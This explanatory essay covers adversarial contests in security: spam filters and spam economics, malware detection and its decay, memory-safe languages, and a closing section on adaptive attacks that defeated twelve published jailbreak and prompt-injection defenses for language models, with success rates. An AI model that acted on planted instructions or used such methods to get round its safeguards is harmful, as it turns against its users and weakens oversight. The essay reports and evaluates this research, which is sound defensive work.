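Three harmless words are enough to get this message through. Lowd and Meek call this a good word attack in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*. The attack is harder in practice because the spammer has to know which words the filter treats as strong evidence of legitimate mail. Graham explains in *Plan for Spam FAQ* that neutral words have almost no effect, since only the fifteen most informative words count. According to Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), Lowd and Meek found that adding random or common words did not work against a simple Bayesian filter. A spammer who can send test messages and see which ones get through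 has a much better chance of finding the right words.

Graham wanted each user to have a filter trained on their own mail. One spam message got past his because it happened to contain "perl", "python" and a friend's surname, but he expected most other people's filters to block it. Diversity among hosts protects against a pathogen in the same way. Large email providers lose some of this protection by using shared filters, but in return they can see the same message arriving in thousands of accounts and combine their users' spam reports.

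Bayesian filters also made misspellings less useful to spammers. Once users had marked a few messages containing "V1agra" as spam, the misspelling became stronger evidence of spam than the correct word, because it almost never appears in real mail. Graham compared most earlier techniques to pesticides that only produce resistant bugs, and hoped that filters that learned from new spam would do better. His own filter missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages and blocked no legitimate ones, but that result came from one person's mail, before spammers had much reason to adapt to the filter.

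### A game between spammer and filter

Two years later, spammers were already inserting harmless words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues modeled the contest in *Adversarial Classification* (2004) as a game in which each side responds to the other but gives something up to do so. In their main experiments, the spammer gains 20 points for each spam message that gets through and loses 1 point for each word added, so adding up to 20 words is worthwhile. The filter gains 1 point for each correct decision and loses 1 for each spam message it misses. It loses 10, 100 or 1,000 points for blocking a legitimate message.

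The game begins with an ordinary Bayesian filter trained on unaltered mail. The spammer knows exactly how this filter works, finds the cheapest change that would get each message through, and makes the change if it costs less than it earns. The filter then responds by working backwards. For every message that arrives, it considers which original spam messages the spammer would have turned into this one, and adds up their probabilities:

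P(message | spam) = Σ P(original | spam)

If the total is high enough, the filter blocks the message even though its words look innocent.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. The table gives the number of spam messages missed when the penalty for blocking a legitimate message is 10 points.

| What the spammer can do | Ordinary filter | Filter that expects the changes |
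|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | not applicable |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding words to spam completely defeated the ordinary filter, and the adapted filter recovered all of the loss. The adapted filter also blocked no legitimate messages in that test, while the ordinary filter blocked two. In the model, spammers always disguise suspicious messages, so a message that openly looks like spam is probably legitimate. This benefit is unlikely outside the model, because real spammers are less consistent.

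Dalvi and colleagues also let the two sides play repeatedly, with the spammer adding words and the filter retraining each time. The contest never settled, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. When the spammer added one set of harmless words, the retrained filter stopped treating them as innocent, so the spammer switched to another set. The first set then disappeared from the spam, so the filter treated it as innocent again after the next retraining, and the spammer could go back to it. Retraining helped in every round but had to continue forever. The result also suggests that a filter should keep some old spam in its training data, or it will lose its protection against tricks that spammers have stopped using.

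The model assumes that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer knows every detail of the original filter. It also assumes that nobody tampers with the mail used for training, but a spammer can do that by sending spam full of ordinary words. When users mark it as spam, the filter learns to treat those words as suspicious and blocks more legitimate mail. An attacker who controls 1 percent of the training messages can make some filters unusable this way. Dalvi and colleagues expected that people would always have to intervene regularly, for instance to add new kinds of evidence.

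The most important omission may be that the value of a delivered message can change. Suppose the odds that a message is spam are a million to one, and each harmless word the spammer adds divides them by three. The spammer needs 13 words to bring the odds below even. If each word takes 1 point off the spammer's earnings, the attack is worthwhile when a delivered message earns 20 points but not when it earns 10. A defender could therefore stop this attack by halving what a delivered message earns, without improving the filter.

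### What a spam message earns

In 2008, people speculated about how much spammers earned but had little evidence. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured it in *Spamalytics* by infiltrating Storm, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that sent spam. They ran eight infected machines that relayed instructions from Storm's operators to the computers sending the messages. In those instructions, they replaced links to an online pharmacy with links to a harmless copy they controlled. The copy could not take payments, so they counted a sale whenever a visitor reached the purchase page.

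In 26 days, almost 350 million messages produced 28 sales, or one for every 12.5 million. The orders would have been worth $2,731.88. The researchers estimated they had seen about 1.5 percent of Storm's activity, so the whole pharmacy campaign probably brought in about $7,000 a day, or $3.5 million a year if it ran continuously. These totals are rough because, with only 28 sales, chance alone leaves a range of about 19 to 40 sales. Kanich and colleagues also warned against applying their rate to other campaigns.

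Spam is profitable if

sales per million messages × profit per sale > cost of sending a million messages

The Storm botnet's spam produced about 0.08 sales per million messages. Each sale was worth close to $100, and the spammer would typically keep about half, so a million messages earned about $4. Other spammers reportedly charged a little under $80 to send that many. At that price, Storm's campaign would have lost money, so Kanich and colleagues suggest that its owners were sending their own spam at much lower cost.

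This formula helps explain why better filters reduced the spam people saw without stopping spammers. If a filter blocks half of the messages that used to get through, sales per million messages sent fall by half, but a spammer with a cheap botnet can send twice as many. Kanich and colleagues say that filtering led spammers to send more, and that margins in the pharmacy campaign might be thin enough for a new defense to hurt spammers financially.

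### Following the money to the banks

By 2010, most spammers worked on commission. An "affiliate program" ran the online shops, took payments and arranged delivery, while spammers found customers and typically kept 30 to 50 percent of each sale. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) looked for the weakest point in this business. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam over three months, visited the sites, and identified which programs ran the shops selling medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. They then made more than 100 purchases and worked with the bank that issued their cards to see where the money went.

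Three banks handled payments for more than 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods in the study. Other parts of the business were also concentrated. For instance, one Russian company had registered almost 40 percent of the domain names. But spammers could easily find another registrar, whereas few banks would knowingly accept them as customers. The next table combines estimates from Levchenko and colleagues with estimates from a later study by some of the same researchers.

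| What the defender takes away | Cost of replacing it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| The wording of a message | Almost nothing | Software varies every message |
| A hijacked computer | About 0.5 to 20 cents | Available on demand |
| A domain name | Under $1 in bulk | Minutes |
| An account for taking card payments | Fees and lost deposits, sometimes over $1 million | Days or weeks |

Banks hold back part of a seller's revenue as a deposit in case customers dispute their payments. For risky businesses, the deposit is commonly 10 percent of revenue, held for 90 to 180 days, and the seller can lose all of it if the bank closes the account. Spammers can replace a blocked message for free, but closing a seller's payment account stops sales through it by every spammer who works for that seller, even if their messages get past filters.

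Levchenko and colleagues doubted that pressuring the sellers' banks would work quickly enough. They suggested instead that American banks refuse to pay the few banks that spammers used. Brand owners soon tried to pressure the sellers' banks through the card networks. An investigator bought something from a shop to find out which bank took the payment, the brand owner complained to Visa or Mastercard, and the network could fine a bank that did not act.

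*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani et al., 2012) followed 40 affiliate programs over two years, using 429 successful purchases and records of about 170 complaints. Accounts usually disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. When 185 accounts stopped working without a complaint, the program's next sale went through the same bank in 36 percent of cases. When 48 accounts stopped working after a complaint, the next sale went through the same bank in only 11 percent of cases, so complaints seem to have forced programs to find a new bank.

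Complaints did not usually put a program out of business. Of the closed accounts that had drawn complaints, 21 percent were ones after which McCoy and colleagues could make no further purchases, compared with 18 percent of the other closed accounts. The comparison may understate the effect of complaints, since it includes only accounts that closed and complaints caused many of the closures. For pirated software, the figures were 38 and 18 percent, though the 38 percent represents only 6 of 16 accounts.

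The software campaign was more effective because one manufacturer pursued every program and complained about each new account as it appeared. Savage (2013), who worked on all three studies, identifies the company as Microsoft and reports that 90 percent of the programs selling pirated software shut down. Pharmacies faced less thorough pressure and had larger profits to protect. One spammer complained that "Visa is burning us with napalm", but most of the pharmacies survived.

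The sellers adapted too. Some pharmacies telephoned new customers or demanded a copy of their identity documents, hoping to expose investigators. One spammer reported that only about 10 percent of orders were being completed. Other shops stopped selling the products of whichever company was complaining, or sold generic drugs under names that few customers recognized. In 2010, close to 90 percent of pharmacy payments carried the correct label for the type of business, but within two years about 70 percent carried a false one. One software seller took payments through a Spanish car rental agency's account. By 2016, payment companies that served counterfeiters were sharing lists of suspected investigators (McCoy, 2016).

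These responses kept some programs running, but unlike misspelling a word, most of them reduced sales or raised the risk of losing an account. Customers were often unwilling to switch payment methods. Pandey, Brunt and McCoy (2017), in *Undermining Cybercrime*, studied the leaked records of vDOS, a service that people paid to flood websites with traffic. After vDOS lost access to PayPal, it relied on Bitcoin, and customers who had used ordinary payment methods were unlikely to switch.

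### Sender reputation and authentication

Email providers also judge messages by who sends them. Kanich and colleagues checked 40,864 of Storm's computers against a public blacklist of addresses that had sent spam, and found 81 percent of them on it. Most of these were listed before the researchers saw them receive any orders, and half of the rest were listed within an hour and a half. Delivery rates at most email domains were lower after a computer was listed. But a blacklist has limited effect when a replacement computer costs a few cents, and Kanich and colleagues say blacklists drove spammers to build large botnets.

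A sender's name is more useful evidence than the address of a computer, provided that the sender cannot fake it. Providers check it with three systems:

- SPF lets the owner of a domain publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail.
- DKIM adds a cryptographic signature that the receiving server can check.
- DMARC requires at least one of these checks to match the domain in the "From" line, and lets the owner ask providers to reject messages that fail.

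For years, many legitimate senders did not use these systems, so providers could not reject all mail that failed their checks. In February 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring all three from bulk senders, which Google defines as those sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. Bulk senders must also offer a simple way to unsubscribe and keep the share of recipients who report their mail as spam below 0.3 percent. Microsoft introduced similar authentication rules for its consumer email services in 2025.

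Google reported that unauthenticated messages to Gmail users fell by 65 percent, or 265 billion, in 2024. The drop is good evidence that senders complied, but it doesn't show how much fraud the rules prevented. Many of those messages were probably legitimate mail from badly configured systems, and criminals can still pass authentication by registering their own domains or using stolen accounts.

Authentication is still useful against those criminals because it links a sender's past behavior to a domain name. A new domain costs under a dollar, but a good reputation takes time to build, and a burst of spam complaints can destroy it. Modern filters combine this reputation with the message's content, authentication results and user reports, so a spammer who improves only the wording can still be caught by the other signals.

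### Spam written by AI

Language models have made good wording even easier to produce. The security company Barracuda and researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago estimated in 2025 that AI wrote about 51 percent of the spam Barracuda had detected that April. The share was about 14 percent for emails that impersonate a colleague or executive to request money. To train their detector of AI-written text, the researchers treated messages from before ChatGPT's release as human-written. The sample shows that spammers use AI, but it doesn't show that AI helps them get past filters, because Barracuda had already caught all of these messages.

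There is better evidence that AI can write persuasive messages. In a trial with 101 participants published in late 2024, 54 percent clicked on a link in personalized phishing emails (messages that impersonate someone trustworthy) that AI had researched and written automatically. Emails by human experts did equally well, while 12 percent clicked on a link in generic phishing emails. When Reuters and one of the same researchers sent chatbot-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers in 2025, about 11 percent clicked.

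AI mainly changes the economics of targeted fraud. Storm's operators needed 12.5 million messages per sale because they sent much the same pitch to everyone. Researching each victim used to take a person's time, which limited tailored messages to valuable targets. If software can do this research for a few cents, smaller targets become worthwhile, and messages can vary enough that filters have fewer copies to compare. Criminals still need accounts or domains to send from and some way to collect the money. AI providers can also ban the accounts criminals use to write the messages.

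### Usable inboxes and other channels

Filters have kept email usable. Google says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9 percent of spam, phishing and malware, or nearly 15 billion messages a day. Even at that rate, about 15 million unwanted messages could get through every day. Spammers have not given up. The security company Kaspersky estimated that 47 percent of all email sent in 2024 was spam.

Fraud by text message has also grown. Americans reported losing $470 million in 2024 to scams that began with a text, more than five times as much as in 2020, according to the US Federal Trade Commission. Better email filters may account for some of this growth, but phones and messaging apps have also become more attractive to criminals for other reasons. Email was still the most common way scammers contacted people who reported fraud to the commission in 2024.

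Targeting the payment bottleneck works less well against these scams than it did against online pharmacies. A pharmacy needed card payments because customers could easily shop elsewhere. A scammer who has persuaded a victim that a relative is in trouble, or that an investment is about to pay off, can often talk the victim through a bank transfer or a cryptocurrency purchase. The scammer then has no merchant account for Visa or Mastercard to close.

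## Malware and the software it attacks

Defenders against malware, which is software designed to harm or hijack a computer, can try to recognize malicious programs or remove something those programs rely on, such as a flaw in the software under attack. Removal is like closing a spammer's bank account, which stops sales through that account however the spammer words the messages. Recognition can start working the same day, but malware authors can often defeat it by changing their programs. Removal takes years and covers only some attacks, but its gains have lasted longer.

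### Signatures and self-rewriting programs

The oldest way to recognize malware is to look for a signature, a pattern found in a known malicious program and preferably in no harmless one. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, gives a minimal example. A virus, which is a program that copies itself into other programs, puts the line "1234567" at the top of every program it infects, so a computer that refuses to run programs with that first line is safe from it. If the virus's author changes the line to "123456", the signature no longer matches.

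Some viruses make such changes by themselves. Cohen describes one that adds random statements between its working instructions whenever it copies itself. The added statements don't affect what the virus does, so every copy still works, but few copies look alike. Even if the virus has only one statement to add, and 50 places where it can add it or leave it out, it has 2^50 possible forms, or about a quadrillion. A signature that covers the whole text of one form misses all the others.

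Antivirus companies can look for parts that all copies of a piece of malware share, but its author may disguise those too. Signatures remain useful against old malware that criminals reuse unchanged, because they are quick to check and rarely flag harmless programs.

### Cohen's proof and its limits

Cohen also proved that no program can tell every virus from every other program without error. Suppose D is a perfect detector that always finishes and always gives the right answer. Someone could then write a program, C, that begins by running D on C itself:

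- If D reports that C is a virus, C infects nothing.
- If D reports that C is not a virus, C infects another program.

D is wrong in both cases, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, reaches the same conclusion from the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will finish running. Evans takes any program P, prevents it from changing real files, and adds a final step that infects another program. The combined program acts as a virus only if P finishes. A perfect virus detector could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Similar arguments apply to almost any question about what a program will do, so a different definition of malware would not help.

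The proof shows only that every detector is wrong about some programs. A detector could still be right nearly all the time. It could also avoid missing any viruses by flagging every program, or avoid false alarms by flagging none. Companies that sell detectors choose a balance between missed viruses and false alarms. The proof also assumes a computer with unlimited memory. On a real computer, a perfect detector could in principle simulate every possible state, but even 16 kilobytes of memory have more than 10^39,000 states, which is too many to simulate in practice.

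The proof also does not prevent a defender from restricting what programs can do. For example, a computer could give an unknown program a temporary copy of the computer's files and delete the copy afterwards. The program could not infect the real files, so nobody would need to know whether it was a virus. But this would also stop useful programs from saving their work, and Evans thinks the hard part is defining harmful behavior precisely enough to block it without blocking too much else.

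Cohen concluded that for any virus there is a detector that catches it, and for any detector there is a virus that evades it. The first claim needs qualifying, because a later theorem, which 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) pairs with Cohen's, shows that some viruses evade every error-free detector. We can't infer much about durability from either theorem, because neither measures how much work it takes to find a program that evades a given detector.

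### Detectors that age

A machine-learning detector learns from programs that people have labeled as malicious or harmless, so it can catch malware that matches no signature. Researchers usually report its performance as an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged programs that are malicious) with recall (the share of malicious programs that it flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

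By 2018, researchers had published scores as high as 0.99 out of a possible 1 for Android malware detectors, and the problem seemed almost solved.

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) retested two well-known detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10 percent of them malicious. With the apps divided at random into training and test sets, DREBIN scored 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. Trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years, they scored 0.58 and 0.32. In an average month of that second test, DREBIN caught 48 percent of the malware and MaMaDroid 20 percent.

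Random splits hide this decay because malware comes in families of closely related programs. Suppose a family of ten programs first appears in 2016. If 90 percent of all apps are randomly assigned to the training set, the chance that a family member in the test set has no relatives in the training set is about one in a billion. In real use, a detector trained in 2014 would have had none of the family in its training data. Random splits therefore mostly test whether a detector can recognize relatives of malware it was trained on.

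The share of malware in the test also affects a detector's score. MaMaDroid scored 0.99 in a test where 86 percent of the apps were malicious. If a detector catches 90 percent of malware and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless apps, for example, a larger share of its alarms will be false when fewer of the apps are malicious.

| In a test of 1,000 apps | 10 percent malicious | 90 percent malicious |
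|---|---|---|
| Malicious apps flagged | 90 | 810 |
| Harmless apps flagged | 45 | 5 |
| Precision | 67 percent | 99 percent |
| F1 score | 0.77 | 0.94 |

The detector is the same in both columns, but it looks much better when there are few harmless apps for it to flag.

Newer detectors still perform worse over time. In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) collected 858,859 Android apps from 2013 to 2025 and trained several detectors on the apps from 2013. The detector that did best on apps from 2014 used features of the apps' code and settings. It scored 0.92 on apps from 2014, 0.40 on apps from 2016 and 2017, and 0.36 on apps from 2018 to 2025. These are averages, and scores varied greatly from year to year.

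Malware authors cause some of this decay deliberately. *Trident* (2026) cites research showing that they often submitted early versions of their programs to public scanning services and kept changing them until no scanner raised an alarm. But Kamol and colleagues found that harmless apps had changed more since 2013 than malicious ones, probably because Android and developers' habits had changed. A detector can therefore lose accuracy even if no attacker adapts to it, so a falling score does not directly measure evasion.

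AI agents that examine each app may lose accuracy more slowly over time. *Moirae* (2026) describes a system that runs an app and observes its behavior, with no training on labeled malware for the task. On apps from 2017 to 2021, its accuracy stayed between about 87 and 92 percent, while that of an older type of detector fell from 92 to 62 percent. But the AI models behind the system were probably trained on text written after 2021, which may discuss the same malware. That would be another version of the problem with random splits. The system also missed about 23 percent of malware from 2021, partly because some malicious apps do nothing suspicious until certain conditions are met.

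### What retraining costs

The usual remedy for decay is to label new apps and retrain the detector. Pendlebury and colleagues compared the benefit of doing this with the number of apps that experts would have to label over two years. They chose the apps the detector was least certain about. The last column is based on a 2016 estimate they cite, that an average company could label 80 apps a day.

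| Apps labeled | DREBIN's score | Days of labeling for one company |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0 |
| 709 (1 percent) | 0.71 | 9 |
| 7,189 (10 percent) | 0.80 | 90 |
| 71,988 (all) | 0.82 | 900 |

Labeling the first 1 percent of the apps provides more than half of the possible improvement. Labeling all of them would take longer than the two years in which they appeared and would hardly improve on labeling 10 percent. Even this sample is small compared with an app store. *DRMD* (2025) cites an estimate that developers submit up to 10,000 apps a day to Google Play.

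Results for Windows are similar. Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026) report in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* an average score of 0.66 without retraining, 0.91 with every new program labeled, and 0.90 with a well-chosen 10 percent labeled. They also tried letting the detector label new programs itself to reduce the labeling work. Its score fell to 0.61 or lower, worse than with no retraining, because it was trained on its own mistakes.

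Retraining slows the decay but may not stop it. With 400 newly labeled apps a month, the best method that Kamol and colleagues tested scored 0.96 on apps from 2014, 0.87 on those from 2016 and 2017, and 0.71 on those from 2018 to 2025.

### Memory-safe languages

Many attacks rely on memory-safety flaws, which let a program read or write memory that it should not access. Such a flaw can let an attacker take control of the program. The programming languages C and C++ largely rely on programmers to avoid these flaws. Memory-safe languages such as Rust, Java and Kotlin prevent most of them by rejecting unsafe code before it runs or checking each access while it runs. If a program doesn't have the flaw that an attack relies on, rewriting the malware doesn't help the attacker.

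Google began to favor memory-safe languages for new Android code around 2019. It recorded 223 memory-safety flaws in Android in 2019, 85 in 2022 and, according to The Hacker News (2025), fewer than 50 in 2024. Google (2024) reports that their share of all Android flaws fell from 76 percent in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20 percent for the first time in 2025. The number of memory-safety flaws also fell by about 26 percent a year from 2019 to 2024, so their share did not shrink over those years just because other kinds of flaws became more common.

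Google achieved this without rewriting its old code, as Help Net Security's *The number of Android memory safety vulnerabilities has tumbled, and here’s why* notes. Over 70 percent of Android platform code is in memory-unsafe languages, according to the Android Open Source Project. The number of flaws could still fall because most of them are in new code. Cybersecurity Dive quotes Google's explanation that code "matures and gets safer with time", as people find and fix its flaws.

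Suppose programmers add 100 memory-safety flaws a year, and people find and fix half of the existing ones each year. The number found settles at 100 a year. If programmers then stop adding flaws, people find 50 in the first year, 25 in the second and about 3 in the fifth, even though nobody has replaced any old code. The number found in Android fell more slowly, partly because its developers kept writing some C++.

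Rust code can still have memory-safety flaws, because programmers may bypass some of the checks in certain blocks, which make up about 4 percent of Android's Rust. Google found one such flaw in roughly 5 million lines of Rust and fixed it before release. Vander Stoep compares this rate, 0.2 per million lines, with about 1,000 per million lines in Android's C and C++. A rate based on a single flaw is very uncertain, but even 1 per million lines, near the top of the plausible range, would be about a thousand times lower than the C and C++ rate. The comparison is still somewhat unfair, because people have had many more years to find flaws in the older code.

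A second defense would have stopped the Rust flaw from giving an attacker control on most phones that use Google's default settings. Android's memory manager places inaccessible regions around some blocks of memory, so the program would have crashed instead. Not all Android manufacturers use this memory manager, though Google is trying to make it mandatory.

Google's programmers seem to have gained from switching to Rust, whereas farmers lose some of their crop to a refuge. Rust changes spend about 25 percent less time in review than C++ changes, and Google reverses medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. These gains make the defense easier to sustain. But Rust doesn't protect against stolen passwords, mistakes in a program's logic, or users who install a malicious app and give it the permissions it requests.

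### Allow-lists and hardware protection

Application allow-listing can stop some of the malware that users install by mistake. The computer runs only programs that its owner or manufacturer has approved. A virus cannot get around this by rewriting itself, because none of its versions are approved. iPhones largely work this way, since Apple must approve the software they run.

Attackers can get around an allow-list by taking over an approved program or misusing the operating system's built-in tools. They can also tamper with a program before its publisher releases it. In 2020, investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had inserted malicious code into an update from SolarWinds, an American software company. The update had the company's genuine digital signature, and about 18,000 customers installed it. An allow-list also requires someone to approve every new program and update, so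 it suits cash registers and factory machines better than programmers' laptops.

Hardware can limit the damage from memory-safety flaws in code that nobody has rewritten. Since the early 2000s, processors have been able to mark areas of memory as data and refuse to run instructions from them. Attackers found ways around this protection within a few years, but it made their work harder.

A newer method, memory tagging, gives each small block of memory one of 16 tags. A program must present the matching tag to use the block. A random wrong access has about a 1 in 16 chance of matching, so by the escape formula, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 48 percent of the time. But a mismatch usually crashes the program, so an attacker who guesses is likely to be noticed. Researchers showed in 2024 that attackers can sometimes learn the tags without guessing. Tagging also takes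 some memory, slows programs somewhat, and needs a recent processor. Apple built always-on tagging into the iPhone 17 in 2025, but this doesn't protect people with older phones.

### Software monoculture and address randomization

In a software monoculture, most computers run the same software, so an attack that works on one is likely to work on the rest. In May 2017, the WannaCry malware spread through a flaw in Windows to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, two months after Microsoft had released a fix. Cohen argued in 1984 that users should have a variety of defenses, so that no single virus could defeat them all.

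Host diversity can make a pathogen die out if there are enough types of host, but that is hard to achieve with software because an infected computer can reach thousands of others within minutes and there are only a few widely used operating systems. Using several limits how many computers one attack can affect, but each needs its own repairs, and an attacker targeting a particular company can choose the weakest. Security software can be a monoculture too. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

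Address randomization creates some variety among computers that run the same program. Each time the program starts, the operating system puts the program's parts in randomly chosen places in memory, so an attack that depends on a particular location usually fails. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle, with the layout as the secret.

The protection depends on the number of possible layouts. Some early systems had only 65,536, and in 2004 researchers defeated the defense on a test server in less than four minutes on average by guessing repeatedly. With 268 million layouts, a typical number on newer systems, guessing at the same rate would take about ten days and cause crashes throughout. Attackers therefore prefer to find a second flaw that reveals the layout. Randomization still makes their work harder because they need two flaws instead of one, but it does not affect attacks that do not depend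 on memory locations.

### Flaws and repairs in 2026

These defenses still leave many flaws that programmers must find and repair one at a time. The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published in the main public catalog in 2026 by November 13, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). By another count, 48,150 were published in all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI. Many researchers and companies now do this, and no single program dominates. Cornelißen reports that VulnCheck credited Anthropic, which runs a search program called Project Glasswing, with 442 flaws by November 9, or about 0.5 percent of the year's total. The catalog also grew because more organizations can now file entries, according to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard.

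The increase sped up during the year. Zero Day Clock counted 57,883 flaws in the first eight months of 2026, or about 7,200 a month. Since then the rate has been roughly 16,000 a month.

Attackers exploit only about 1.4 percent of published flaws, and VulnCheck reports that this share has been stable. But at that rate, attackers would exploit about 1,400 of 100,000 published flaws, compared with about 670 at the same rate in 2025. Some recent flaws may also be exploited later. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the share was about 1 percent in July among flaws that AI discovered. It quotes a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them.

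Since attackers ignore most flaws, a company can gain a lot by fixing the right ones first. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) recommends considering evidence of exploitation, how exposed the affected computers are and how much an attack would harm the business, as well as the flaw's severity score. The workload is still large. Google's November 2026 Android update alone fixed more than 200 flaws (Arghire, 2026, *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*).

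Finding a flaw does not protect anyone until a fix exists and users install it. In the meantime, attackers may find the same flaw with their own AI tools.

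## Published AI defenses retested by attackers who knew them

Tests of AI defenses can mislead, much as a malware detector can score well on programs from the same years as its training data and then miss newer ones. Many researchers use a static evaluation, in which they try a fixed list of known attacks against a new defense and report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their goal. In an adaptive evaluation, the attackers study the defense first and keep revising their attacks until one works or the budget runs out.

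A low attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence that a defense will last, because the attacks are older than the defense. Suppose a defense blocks 990 of 1,000 known attacks, for an attack success rate of 1 percent. Once attackers learn which ten still work, they use only those, and most attempts may then succeed even though the defense has not changed. Nasr and colleagues add that defenders often use known attacks to design the defense, so a test on similar attacks partly measures how well the defense stops the attacks it was built around.

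A static test may not distinguish a defended model from an undefended one. Nasr and colleagues tried a standard attack from a public benchmark on GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model with no added defense, and it never succeeded. Their automated search succeeded in 75 percent of the same scenarios. A useless defense added to this model would probably have scored perfectly on the static test.

### Broken defenses for image classifiers

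Researchers had already retested defenses in this way for image classifiers, AI models that label pictures. Small changes to the pixels, often too slight for people to notice, can make a classifier give the wrong label. Researchers call the altered pictures adversarial examples and have published many defenses against them.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner got past all ten published methods they tested for detecting pictures altered to fool AI systems. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, examined nine defenses accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on disrupting the calculations that attack programs use to find weak points. Once the researchers adjusted their programs, six of the seven failed completely and the other failed in part.

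Defenders then began to test their own work with adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) still defeated thirteen more defenses whose inventors had tried such attacks. Researchers have less reason than outsiders to keep attacking their own defense, because they may have nothing left to publish if they break it.

### Twelve defenses for language models

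In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, reported the same pattern in language models after retesting 12 published defenses. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker. Others were meant to stop prompt injection, where someone plants instructions in material an AI agent will read, such as an email, to make the agent act against its user.

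| Type of defense | Defenses tested | Attack success when retested |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the model's prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95 percent or more |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96 to 100 percent |
| A separate model that filters text | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 71 percent for PIGuard, 90 percent or more for the others |
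| A hidden check that the attacker is assumed not to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel, 95 percent for MELON |

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. For example, attacks on MetaSecAlign succeeded 2 percent of the time on a static benchmark, but 96 percent of the time in the retest.

The team picked the attack it thought most likely to work against each defense and checked the successes by hand, because automated graders can be fooled. The rates can't be used to rank the defenses, because they were tested on different benchmarks. The 12 defenses were well known rather than a random sample, so their failure does not show that every published defense would fail.

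MELON is a good test of Kerckhoffs' principle because it depends on a secret. On Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, the search succeeded 76 percent of the time with no information about MELON and 95 percent with full knowledge of its design. Secrecy therefore gave some protection, but MELON's inventors had already published the design.

Nasr and colleagues tested most of the prompt-injection defenses on a benchmark of simulated office work, such as handling messages and travel bookings. The next table gives their results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The number of queries is the median needed for a first successful attack, excluding scenarios where the search failed.

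| Defense | Success of static attack | Success of adaptive search | Queries needed | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 percent | 100 percent | 13 | 74 percent |
| Spotlighting | 28 percent | 99 percent | 14 | 75 percent |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 percent | 95 percent | 14 | 73 percent |
| PromptGuard | 26 percent | 94 percent | 21 | 72 percent |
| Model Armor | 28 percent | 90 percent | 22 | 59 percent |
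| Protect AI Detector | 15 percent | 90 percent | 30 | 39 percent |
| MELON | 0 percent | 89 percent | 20 | 58 percent |
| PIGuard | 0 percent | 71 percent | 46 | 39 percent |

PIGuard resisted the search best, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. Nasr and colleagues question whether the filters would keep even this small advantage if their owners tuned them to an acceptable false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that a defense wrongly flags. The two defenses that add instructions to the prompt barely reduced the agent's usefulness but added almost no protection.

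The underlying model also mattered. On GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 47 percent of scenarios with Spotlighting and 75 percent without it. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would produce high success rates on GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not test this.

### People against automated search

More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes by trying to defeat some of the same defenses. In each of the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the automated search attempted, at least one contestant succeeded. The search succeeded in 69 percent of them.

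This comparison favors the people, because hundreds of them worked independently while the search ran only once on each scenario. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75 percent, slightly more than the search, and the other two succeeded in fewer than the search. Even so, a developer who relies only on automated testing would probably miss attacks that a large group of people could find.

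Contestants eventually beat every scenario, but most of their submissions failed. Against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1 percent of submissions worked without MELON and 0.4 percent worked with it. That reduction helps against an attacker who gives up after a few tries, but by the escape formula, 500 independent submissions at a 0.4 percent success rate would still have about an 87 percent chance of at least one success. The measured success rates are rough. With several other defenses, submissions succeeded more often than without them, which suggests that differences in who took part and how often they tried also affected the results.

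### What a large budget leaves open

The attackers in these tests had ample computing power. Nasr and colleagues count a defense as secure if breaking it would take more computing power than anyone has, as with good ciphers, but not if a cluster of ordinary AI chips can break it in a day.

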